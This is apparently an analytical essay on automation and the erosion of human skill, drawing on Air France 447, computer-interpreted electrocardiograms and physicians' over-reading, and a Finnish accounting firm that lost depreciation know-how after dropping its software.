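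Nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study alone can't show that they had got worse. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues used as their model, makes skill erosion a plausible explanation. Its researchers trained pilots to a set standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills lasted well, but memory for procedures and the ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. Hand-eye skills last only if pilots first learn them thoroughly, so Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result may not apply to future pilots who get less basic training.

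### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after ten past two, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying, the less experienced of the two copilots, said "I have the controls".

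The aircraft had been cruising steadily and needed only gentle handling. The pilot flying made large movements to keep the wings level and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, so the aircraft climbed quickly and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although recovery required lowering it.

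Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The recordings end less than three minutes later, with the aircraft falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute. The left-hand airspeed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61.

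The crew also had poor information. The computers had rejected the airspeed measurements but displayed no message to say so. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the nose should be raised. The stall warning cut out whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid. Deep in the stall, lowering the nose could therefore restart the warning, and raising the nose could stop it. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded to the warning by pulling up.

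All three pilots had the required licences and ratings. Both copilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. But crews knew the scenario in advance, and neither copilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The margin before a stall is much smaller at cruising height. The BEA wrote of "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude", and in that respect the copilots' situation looks more like never-skilling than skill erosion. In the previous six months the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings.

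Other crews had survived the same fault, but the BEA found that they had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and had tended to treat stall warnings as false. Because their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, the airline, manufacturer and regulators considered the risk under control and concentrated on improving the probes. The good outcomes hid that crews were not responding as the safety plan assumed.

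### Who answered for the crash

The BEA's report described how the pilots' actions led to the accident, but it attributed those actions partly to training, cockpit design and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. It did not assign legal blame. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

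An appeals court reversed this in May 2026, convicting both companies of corporate manslaughter and fining each the maximum €225,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

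The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The pilots only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the aircraft responded to their controls until it stalled, and their own inputs led to the stall. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and the court blamed the companies for failings that contributed to that lack of understanding.

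### What the safety record can prove

Airline flying became many times safer between the 1960s and the 2010s, while cockpits became more automated. Newer generations of jets have had lower fatal accident rates than older ones. If automation has weakened pilots' skills, the harm has been too small to offset the other gains in safety.

The accident record can't show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines also became more reliable over the same decades and airlines introduced better weather radar, ground-proximity warnings and teamwork training for crews. The record also doesn't show that pilots kept their skills. The invented clinic's results improved even as its doctors caught a smaller share of errors, and the same could happen in a cockpit. Accident totals don't provide the useful comparison, which is between today's crews and better-practised crews in the same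 aircraft.

It would also help to know how often automation hands control back unexpectedly and how often crews respond well. Crashes reveal only the worst responses. Incident reports could cover the others, but the BEA found that crews often described incidents too vaguely for investigators to learn much. On the available evidence, airlines were right to automate, and they could reduce the remaining risk by training pilots better for sudden handovers.

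### A test every six months

Airline pilots usually have to pass a check in a simulator every six or twelve months. The captain of Air France 447 had taken his airline's version, the base check, in October 2008 and April 2009. Pilots who fail normally can't return to passenger flights until they have retrained and passed. Few professions test their members' unassisted performance like this, or remove them from work when it is inadequate.

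Rules requiring recent practice are a second safeguard. Casner and colleagues trace the American rules to research on forgetting. Under these rules, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought.

These safeguards protect only the skills they cover. One of the Air France copilots had not landed an A330 since early March, and flew the outward leg to Rio to meet the recent-experience requirement. That flight presumably gave little practice in flying by hand at cruising height. Inspectors were unlikely to notice this gap, because the French authority made only about 80 inspections a year at Air France, for 350,000 flights, and crews knew how to behave when an inspector was on board. An internal review at the airline had already found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly.

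The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and training exercises that surprise the crew. American and European regulators later required training in stalls and other loss-of-control situations. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Its 2022 guidance on *flight-path management* treats hand-flying, using automation and monitoring as parts of the single task of controlling the aircraft's path, speed and height.

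More hand-flying helps only if pilots practise the skills that fade. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they still had computer guidance on which way to move the controls. Casner and colleagues recommend practice without the flight director, and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosing failures.

Their study also gives reason to doubt that ordinary recurrent training restores pilots' ability to diagnose a failure. Seven of the pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures. The study was small and predates much of the newer compulsory training, so it cannot show whether that training works. A more convincing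 test would give pilots unfamiliar failures without warning, before and after the training.

### One pilot or two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying smaller crews in 2021 (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). In January 2025, it postponed its decision on them from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

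In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two. Its main concerns included fatigue, grogginess after waking, a pilot becoming incapacitated and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. EASA put the burden of proof on those who want the change, so its conclusion doesn't prove that the practice is unsafe. It is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology for aircraft that still carry two pilots. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) is about reducing crews, though one would bring the crew alerting systems of existing large aircraft closer to current standards.

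According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's latest concept paper on AI covers advanced automation and could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Pilots' unions want to keep two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign in December 2026, as announced in its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions argue that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over if one falls ill. The unions also have jobs to protect, so their case needs support from other sources.

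Air France 447 provides some evidence that a second pilot helps, though it also shows that a second pilot may not prevent a crash. The emergency began while the captain was resting during cruise, the phase in which manufacturers propose to leave one pilot alone. The two copilots failed to save the aircraft, even after the captain rejoined them. But one copilot noticed the climb and called for a descent, which a pilot flying alone would not have heard. The BEA judged these instructions, though imprecise, sufficient to manage the situation in the short term.

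## Computer-read electrocardiograms since the 1960s

A computer prints a diagnosis on almost every electrocardiogram (ECG), and a doctor has to decide whether it is right. This differs from a pilot's task of taking over when automation stops, because the ECG program seldom stops. Researchers began writing these programs around 1960 and hospitals were using them by the early 1970s, which makes ECG reading medicine's longest experience of infrastructural automation.

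### How a program reads a heartbeat

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. Ten electrodes on the chest and limbs produce 12 signals, called leads, which show the same heartbeat from different angles. A small P wave appears as the heart's upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers do, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. Doctors can use the shape, height and timing of these waves to recognise abnormal rhythms, faults in how electrical signals travel through the heart, and damage to the heart muscle.

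Two teams in Washington DC started to automate ECG interpretation in the late 1950s, as Macfarlane (2022) recounts in *The Application of Computer Techniques to ECG Interpretation*. Hubert Pipberger's program gave each diagnosis a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. This could confuse doctors, because a new finding lowered the probability of an old one that was still present. Cesar Caceres's team instead programmed the criteria that doctors already applied to the standard 12 leads. By about 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary had a system in routine use, which took two technicians to run. In 1980 Marquette introduced 12SL, the first commercial program built into an ECG machine, according to *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, puts computer interpretations in the United States at more than 100 million a year.

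*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement by three American cardiology bodies, describes how a computer reads an electrocardiogram. The program filters out interference from breathing and muscles, builds a typical heartbeat for each lead, finds where each wave starts and ends, and measures it. It then applies diagnostic rules to the measurements. Older programs used fixed thresholds arranged in a decision tree, so a tiny difference between two tracings could push a measurement over a threshold and change the diagnosis. Statistical programs are less sensitive to such differences because they estimate a probability from a database of documented cases.

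Mistakes can enter at any step. Placing a chest electrode two centimetres out of position can cause an important diagnostic error. P waves are small and easily missed, and a program that misses them may misjudge the whole rhythm. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) describes a 50-year-old woman who saw her family doctor about dizziness. Her heart was beating 35 times a minute because signals from the upper chambers were not reaching the lower ones. The printout reported only the mildest form of heart block, and she later needed a pacemaker. The paper also describes a healthy 37-year-old man whose printout at a work check-up read "acute myocardial infarction", a heart attack.

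### The duty to over-read

Cardiologists responded to such errors with a rule that a physician must look at the tracing and confirm or correct the computer's report, a duty known as *over-reading*. Kligfield and colleagues wrote that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". They cited a European comparison of 15 programs on documented cases, in which the median program classified 91.3% of ECGs correctly and the median cardiologist 96.0%. *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* (2017) repeated the rule, as did Katoh and colleagues in 2021.

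In Abbott's terms, physicians handed the first draft to the computer but kept jurisdiction over the diagnosis. They also kept the authority to enforce that jurisdiction, since the physician who signs the report can usually delete any line of the computer's draft. When over-reading fails, the physician probably did not look properly or did not recognise the error.

The number of errors to catch depends heavily on the patients. Katoh and colleagues found wrong computer diagnoses in 2.2% of 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 39% among 526 Polish adults with cardiovascular complaints. The studies used different machines and may have counted errors differently, but ECGs from diseased hearts are also harder to interpret.

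Having doctors review every computer-read tracing immediately may waste effort. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* examined 2,275 emergency patients whose printouts gave one of those two readings. Cardiologists agreed with 96.7% of the readings, and none of the patients had a heart attack. These results support letting emergency doctors finish what they are doing before they review a tracing that the computer calls normal. They don't apply to abnormal printouts, where a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

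### Experiments with wrong printouts

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, ran a crossover trial, meaning that the same doctors worked both with and without the computer's diagnosis. Thirty residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, interpreted 23 tracings. Seeing the printout raised the share of findings they interpreted correctly from 53% to 68% when the printout was right, and lowered that share from 57% to 48% when it was wrong. Chance could explain the fall, but it is less likely to explain how often the residents gave the computer's wrong answer, which was 35% of the time without seeing it and 68% after seeing it.

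The 35% is a reason to read other studies cautiously. Some tracings mislead both people and programs, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong printout has not necessarily deferred to it. The trial also supports using the printouts. If every mistake matters equally, its figures imply that residents do better with the printout as long as it is right on a little over a third of tracings. *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs* (2023) also reports that computer readings improved accuracy in every group, with gains ranging from 10.9% for trainee cardiologists to 19.9% for medical students.

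An incorrect computer reading can do harm even when it doesn't seem to affect the doctor's own interpretation. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, asked 105 residents to interpret one ECG with a short case description and choose a treatment. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack, in which some handouts included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the rest had no computer reading. The two groups' interpretations did not differ significantly, but 30% of the residents with the false reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others.

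Part of this gap came from residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia. Among them, 54% of those with the false reading recommended the procedure, against 25% of those without it. The printout may have served as a second opinion, making them confident enough to act on their diagnosis without changing it. Because the study used only one tracing, the size of the effect could be specific to that case. A hospital that audited only its doctors' written interpretations would not have detected the problem.

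*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that measured confidence directly. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties each read 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. In one round, each ECG carried a single printed diagnosis, and half of these were deliberately wrong. The cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and the others 42.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups were slightly more confident in their correct interpretations when the ECG carried a printed diagnosis, which fits the second-opinion explanation.

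In another round, the fellows chose from four printed diagnoses and did better than when they had none. Novotny and colleagues suggest that machines should print several possibilities so that readers don't fix on one. The idea is sensible, but the test was biased in its favor, because one of the four diagnoses was always correct and the fellows had already seen the tracings twice.

Doctors in ordinary practice also miss such errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom the computer had diagnosed with one of these abnormal rhythms, which can cause strokes. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians corrected 53 of these errors (about 60%), and 12 of the other 36 patients received blood-thinning drugs they didn't need. These figures rely on patient records and leave out any abnormal rhythms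 that the computer failed to report.

Most of these doctors probably knew that the technology was flawed. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* called the printouts "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned as students or trainees to ignore them. ECG programs are infrastructure that people still notice and complain about, which counts against the idea that routine use always leads to trust. But clinicians who say they distrust a printout may still defer to it during a night shift, and interviews can't show how often they do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, should therefore be measured in people's decisions.

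### Thirteen years of corrections in Los Angeles

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the computer's draft with the physician's final report for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. The study counted any difference in wording, so removing a mistaken heart attack finding counted the same as rewording a phrase, but many changes were substantial. Physicians deleted "anterior infarct", which indicates heart-attack damage to the front wall of the heart, from 44.6% of the drafts that contained it. They added "prolonged QT interval", a sign of slow electrical recovery that can precede dangerous rhythms, to 5.6% of the drafts that lacked it.

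The share of reports they changed fell over the period, but unevenly. Newer versions of the 12SL program replaced older ones over the same years:

| Period | Reports changed | Most common software version |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | Version 20 (62% of drafts) |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | Version 22 (44%) |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | Version 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | Version 22 (72%) |
| 2019–20 | 21.7% | Version 22 (65%) |
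| 2021–22 | 25.6% | Version 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 18.4% | Version 23 (98%) |

Better software, which Chiu and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the decline, can't fully explain it. Version 22 produced most of the drafts in both 2015–16 and 2019–20, yet the share of drafts that physicians changed fell by more than half. Version 23 produced only 14% of the drafts in 2019–20. Even if physicians had left all of those untouched, they would have changed only about 25% of the rest, down from 47.6% a few years earlier.

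Something besides the software must have changed, and weaker checking is only one possible explanation. Different physicians may have been reading the ECGs, or the hospital may have changed its practices, and Chiu and colleagues could not account for either. Eight physicians read more than half of the ECGs in the sample, so one physician's retirement or preferred wording could have changed the totals.

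The differences by experience are just as hard to interpret. Physicians less than 15 years out of medical school changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The low rate among the least experienced physicians might mean that they deferred to the computer, but if physicians simply became more willing to overrule it with experience, the rate would not have fallen among the most experienced.

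### Why the correction rate is ambiguous

Leaving aside changes to drafts that were already right, the correction rate is a product:

share of reports changed = share with an error × share of those errors corrected

Physicians change fewer reports if the software makes fewer errors or if they correct a smaller share of those errors. At Cedars-Sinai, they changed about 420 of every 1,000 reports at the start of the period and about 180 at the end. If the early software made errors in 525 of every 1,000 reports, a number invented for illustration, physicians who corrected 80% of them would have changed 420 reports and missed 105 errors.

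If the software then improved until it made errors in only 225 reports, physicians who still corrected 80% of them would correct 180 reports and miss 45. If the software stayed the same but physicians came to correct only about a third of its errors, they would also correct 180 reports, but they would miss 345. A hospital that tracks only corrections would see the same fall in both cases, although its patients would be much worse off in the second.

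The hospital could tell these cases apart with a blind re-reading. It would draw a random sample of old tracings from each period, including some whose reports nobody had changed. It would remove the computer's draft, the physician's final report and the date, mix the years together, and have at least two experienced cardiologists read each tracing independently. Comparing their readings with the drafts would give the software's error rate, and comparing them with the final reports would show how many errors the original physicians caught and how many they introduced.

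Kraik and colleagues did half of this in Poland, where two cardiologists read the electrocardiograms without seeing the computer's readings. That let the team measure the computer's errors, but they had no routine physician reports to compare. The printout has to be hidden from the panel because it might sway them too. The panel's verdict would still be imperfect. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Salerno, Alguire and Waxman, 2003) found substantial disagreement among cardiologists. For heart attacks, the hospital could partly address this by checking the panel's verdicts against blood tests and later diagnoses.

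### How well doctors read ECGs

Over-reading works only if physicians can read ECGs well themselves. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, a 2020 review, combined the results of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary by the medical journal NEJM, average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Training helped, but median accuracy afterwards was only 67%.

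These scores are low for people whose job is to catch a computer's mistakes, but they don't prove that computers made doctors worse. Proving that would require earlier scores from comparable doctors on comparable tests, which are scarce. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* points out that researchers usually wrote their own tests, often with only about ten questions, and had no standard set of tracings. On a ten-question test, one lucky guess raises a score by ten percentage points.

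*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores of 60% in the United States in 2005, 56.6% in Australia in 2007 and 46.4% in South Africa in 2010, and reports 29.4% for the residents it tested in Ethiopia. These results do not establish a decline in skill over time, because each comes from a different test in a different country.

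Never-skilling is equally difficult to establish. Most doctors now in practice trained after printed diagnoses became common, so they have no earlier level of skill to lose. They might have learned more without the printouts, but ECG reading may always have been hard, and teachers who tell students to ignore the printout are still trying to teach the skill. Salerno and colleagues, whose search reached back to 1966, found frequent errors among physicians of every specialty and level of training. They found that these errors seldom harmed patients, perhaps because doctors rarely treat someone based on an ECG alone.

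### Five hundred tracings, then a hundred a year

Cardiology bodies have tried to ensure that doctors can read ECGs by setting a minimum amount of practice. *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* reports the standard from the *ACC/AHA clinical competence statement on electrocardiography and ambulatory electrocardiography* (2001) as 500 supervised readings during training and 100 a year afterwards to maintain competence. It adds that doctors outside cardiology do not read enough ECGs, so it recommends that they use computer assistance. The doctors who rely most on the computer's reading therefore have the least practice in checking it.

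The minimum numbers rest on expert agreement. Salerno and colleagues found no evidence for any particular minimum, either for acquiring the skill or for keeping it. A yearly count is also the same for a physician who reads 100 tracings and one who only signs 100 computer printouts. Pilots who practise flying by hand with the flight director on have a similar problem, because the computer still shows them what to do. But pilots must also pass regular simulator checks, while a quota of readings includes no comparable test.

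Heart-rhythm specialists in the United States have started to put assessed competence ahead of the number of procedures performed, in a new training statement summarised in *Top Things to Know* (St. Laurent, 2026). The statement covers different skills from routine ECG reading, but a comparable check for over-readers could require only a few dozen tracings a year, drawn from cases with known outcomes and read with the printout hidden.

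### Programs that learn from examples

Newer ECG readers use neural networks, which learn patterns from many example tracings instead of following rules that experts wrote. Chiu and colleagues cite research in which such a system's reports matched physicians' final reports more closely than standard software's did, and needed fewer major edits. The networks may well be more accurate, but the number of edits is the same ambiguous measure as before, and a final report is a poor standard if the physician who signed it missed an error.

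Researchers have also trained the networks to detect things that no one can see on a tracing, such as a weakly pumping heart, high blood potassium, or signs of atrial fibrillation while the heart is beating normally. When an older program reports a prolonged QT interval, a physician can check it by measuring the interval with a ruler. But no physician, however skilled at reading ECGs, can use the tracing to check a network's estimate of how strongly the heart pumps. Checking that estimate takes another test, such as an ultrasound of the heart.

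Physicians cannot over-read these findings in the traditional sense, and the loss of ECG skill matters less than access to the follow-up test. False alarms then become expensive. Macfarlane, who spent decades developing a rule-based program, named *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct, as the main hurdle for AI in routine ECG reading. Suppose one patient in 100 has a hidden condition, and a network detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, it would find nine of the ten who are ill and wrongly flag 99 others, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A hospital would have to pay for 108 follow-up tests to find those nine patients. Without those tests, its physicians would have no good way to tell which alarms to believe.

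## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Hospitals have relied on ECG programs for half a century, so it is hard to know how their doctors would manage without them. But one accounting firm in Northern Europe, which automated a difficult part of its accountants' work in 2008, dropped the software seven years later to simplify its computer systems. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the accountants had to do the work themselves again.

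The researchers call the firm AccComp to protect its identity. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books for other companies, including energy companies with large, complicated assets.

### Two sets of depreciation

When a company buys a machine to last ten years, it spreads the cost over several years instead of counting it all against the first year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation. AccComp's accountants had to track depreciation twice, because accounting rules and tax rules can produce different amounts for the same year.

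Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After one year it has deducted €15,000 more for tax than it has written off in its accounts, and after two years €23,750 more. The gap grows until the fourth year and then shrinks. An accountant has to record this gap every year for every asset. If nobody does, the errors pile up and become hard to trace.

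Real cases are more complicated. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, mentions a Finnish option called "shelf-depreciation", in which a company records depreciation in its accounts but defers the tax deduction. The law changed often and official guidance included little on how to fill in the forms, so accountants learned mostly by doing the work. A director of the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that, in principle, every accountant should be able to handle depreciation.

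### Seven years of correct reports

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program that the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program did the calculations for both purposes, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and its vendor updated it whenever the law changed.

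Accountants could press a help key in FAMSyst to see the steps behind a calculation, and the vendor offered training. AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend this training and teach the others.

The program worked extremely well. The tax office had routinely sent questions, but these became rare because the reports no longer contained the usual errors. The accountants began submitting the reports without checking them. Sue (all names are pseudonyms), who had worked at the firm for 15 years, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

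### What the accountants had forgotten

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to run everything on one standard accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much FAMSyst had been doing. The accountants asked for extra features but could not say exactly which ones they needed. One later told the researchers that the firm had left out a "luxury feature" without knowing that it allocated depreciation differences.

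The accountants went back to Excel, and the key user left soon afterwards. FAMSyst had always allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and the remaining accountants didn't know it needed doing, so nobody did it and the balance sheets stopped matching. According to the 2023 paper, the tax agency and clients raised the problem, but in the 2018 report the accountants noticed it themselves. Either way, the errors had been there for months, and one accountant remembered that finding the missing entries took a year.

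The accountants had forgotten how to do some calculations and no longer knew that certain steps existed. The second loss is worse for oversight, because accountants can look up a formula they have forgotten but have no reason to look for a step they don't know exists.

AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. Clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures, and an accountant said AccComp would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them. The extra work also took up the accountants' time. One who had mainly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her working day on fixed assets.

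To relearn the skill, the accountants opened old client records in an offline version of FAMSyst and compared its figures with their own calculations to work out its method. They also studied tax law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

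This recovery is encouraging, but it depended on knowledge that survived in the old records and among the vendor's staff. Afterwards, AccComp still tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system, and it told teams to build their own expertise instead of leaving it to one person.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops. They adapt it from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the slower cure. A tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly feels better at once, for example, but becomes more dependent on coffee. At AccComp, the loop worked like this:

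1. Fixed-asset accounting is burdensome. Accountants can lighten the burden slowly, by practising until the work becomes easy, or immediately, by giving it to software.
2. They rely on the software, it makes no visible mistakes, and they become complacent, assuming that all is well.
3. Complacent accountants pay less attention to the work, so they forget what they knew and stop learning.
4. With less skill, they would find the work harder to do by hand, so they need the software more.

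A second loop involves the managers. The software saves time, which improves the firm's performance, so managers see no business case for making people keep up their skills. AccComp encouraged its accountants to attend outside training but required it only of the key user. It never assessed what the others knew about fixed assets.

The researchers divide the attention lost in the third step into three parts. *Activity awareness* means following what the software does, and the accountants rarely pressed the help key that would have shown them. *Competence maintenance* means keeping up with the rules. An accountant called Amy often stopped paying attention during internal training because the program would apply any new rule anyway. *Output assessment* means checking the results. Her colleague Mary recalled pasting the program's prepared answers into replies to the tax office without much thought.

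The help key may even have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it reassured the accountants that they could get an explanation if they ever needed one, which made it easier to rely on the program without reading any. Designers often propose explanations to help people oversee AI. AccComp's experience suggests that explanations can increase trust without increasing understanding, unless someone requires people to use them.

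Weaker skills caused no delays or errors while FAMSyst ran, because nobody had to do the calculations by hand. The fourth step is therefore the most doubtful part of the diagram as an account of those seven years, since accountants who never tried the work by hand could not notice it getting harder. A program that was always right and a lack of practice may be enough to explain the decline. The managers' loop adds a reason why nobody stepped in.

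Outside pressure could break the loop, as regular simulator checks do for pilots. In Athow's interview *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* (2025), two of the researchers suggest that firms could also ask employees to justify an output at set points, or train them without automation. The 2023 study did not test such measures, and they would take up some of the time that firms bought the software to save.

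### Who answered for the figures

The accountants remained legally responsible for their clients' fixed-asset records even after software took over the calculations. In their 2018 report, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that misconduct in tax reporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

AccComp's managers also believed the knowledge belonged with the accountants. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. She was surprised when the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report, but the firm had done little to ensure that its accountants could give a better answer.

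Pharmacists could safely forget how to make tablets because manufacturers and regulators took over both the work and the duty to check it. The accountants still had the duty to check after AccComp's vendor took over most of the work. They only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. They had some control, because they could have read the explanations and listened in training, but they did not choose to remove the program and had warned that they needed its functions.

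### How much one firm can show

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at the national association. Only four of the interviewees had lost skill themselves.

Nobody tested those four before 2008 or after 2015, so the evidence for their decline is what they and their colleagues remembered. People who have just struggled through a crisis may exaggerate how much they once knew. Errors of memory may also explain why the firm used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 report but for seven years according to the 2023 paper. As precautions, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" in follow-up interviews until the interviewee raised it, and later went back to people whose accounts contained inconsistencies.

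Not all four had lost a skill they once had. Sue had long experience of fixed assets before FAMSyst, so hers is the clearest case of skill erosion. The 2018 report describes another accountant who had not done the work before the program arrived, a case of never-skilling.

The case is also subject to selection bias. The researchers came across it by chance while asking about automation in general, and they would have had nothing to investigate at a firm that dropped similar software without difficulty. They later showed their diagram to four people at two other accounting companies, who all thought it described a real problem. But the researchers had chosen people interested in skill erosion and sent them a summary beforehand, so their agreement is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

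The accountants failed to take over FAMSyst's work. This doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes, because it apparently made none. If AccComp had kept the software, the lost skill might never have mattered. But the accountants had stopped checking its reports, and after it was gone they overlooked a serious omission in their own work. They would probably have missed the same omission in a report from a program they trusted.

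FAMSyst applied rules based on tax law and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the narrow sense, though the researchers count both rule-based and learning systems as "cognitive automation". A language model makes more mistakes than FAMSyst did, which may keep its users alert, but nobody can press a key to see the exact steps behind its answer. The case is most relevant to AI that has become reliable enough for people to stop checking it.

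### Auditors and technology dominance

Auditors examine other companies' accounts, so investors and lenders have a stake in whether auditors keep their judgement. Large professional firms had promoted expert systems as a way to spread scarce knowledge and cut labour costs, but about a decade later had almost entirely abandoned them. In 1998, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* to explain why, and to predict when a system would come to dominate its user's judgement.

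*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's original eight propositions. Four of them predict when people will rely on a system. Beginners rely on it less as they gain experience, and people rely on it more when the task is complex. Experienced people facing a complex task rely more on a system they know well and whose reasoning resembles their own.

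Two more propositions cover the immediate results. The first is that a beginner using an expert-level system risks making bad decisions, partly because a beginner can't tell whether its advice is reasonable. The second is that an expert using a system of matching ability makes better decisions. The last two propositions are that, in the long run, continued use erodes auditors' skills and widespread use slows the growth of the profession's knowledge.

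Sutton and colleagues review studies that tested parts of this. Hampton (2005) found strong support for the propositions about reliance, except the one about familiarity, which the study could not test because every participant claimed to know the system well. Arnold and colleagues (2004) gave an advisory system to insolvency specialists and found that it made novices' decisions more biased and experts' decisions less biased.

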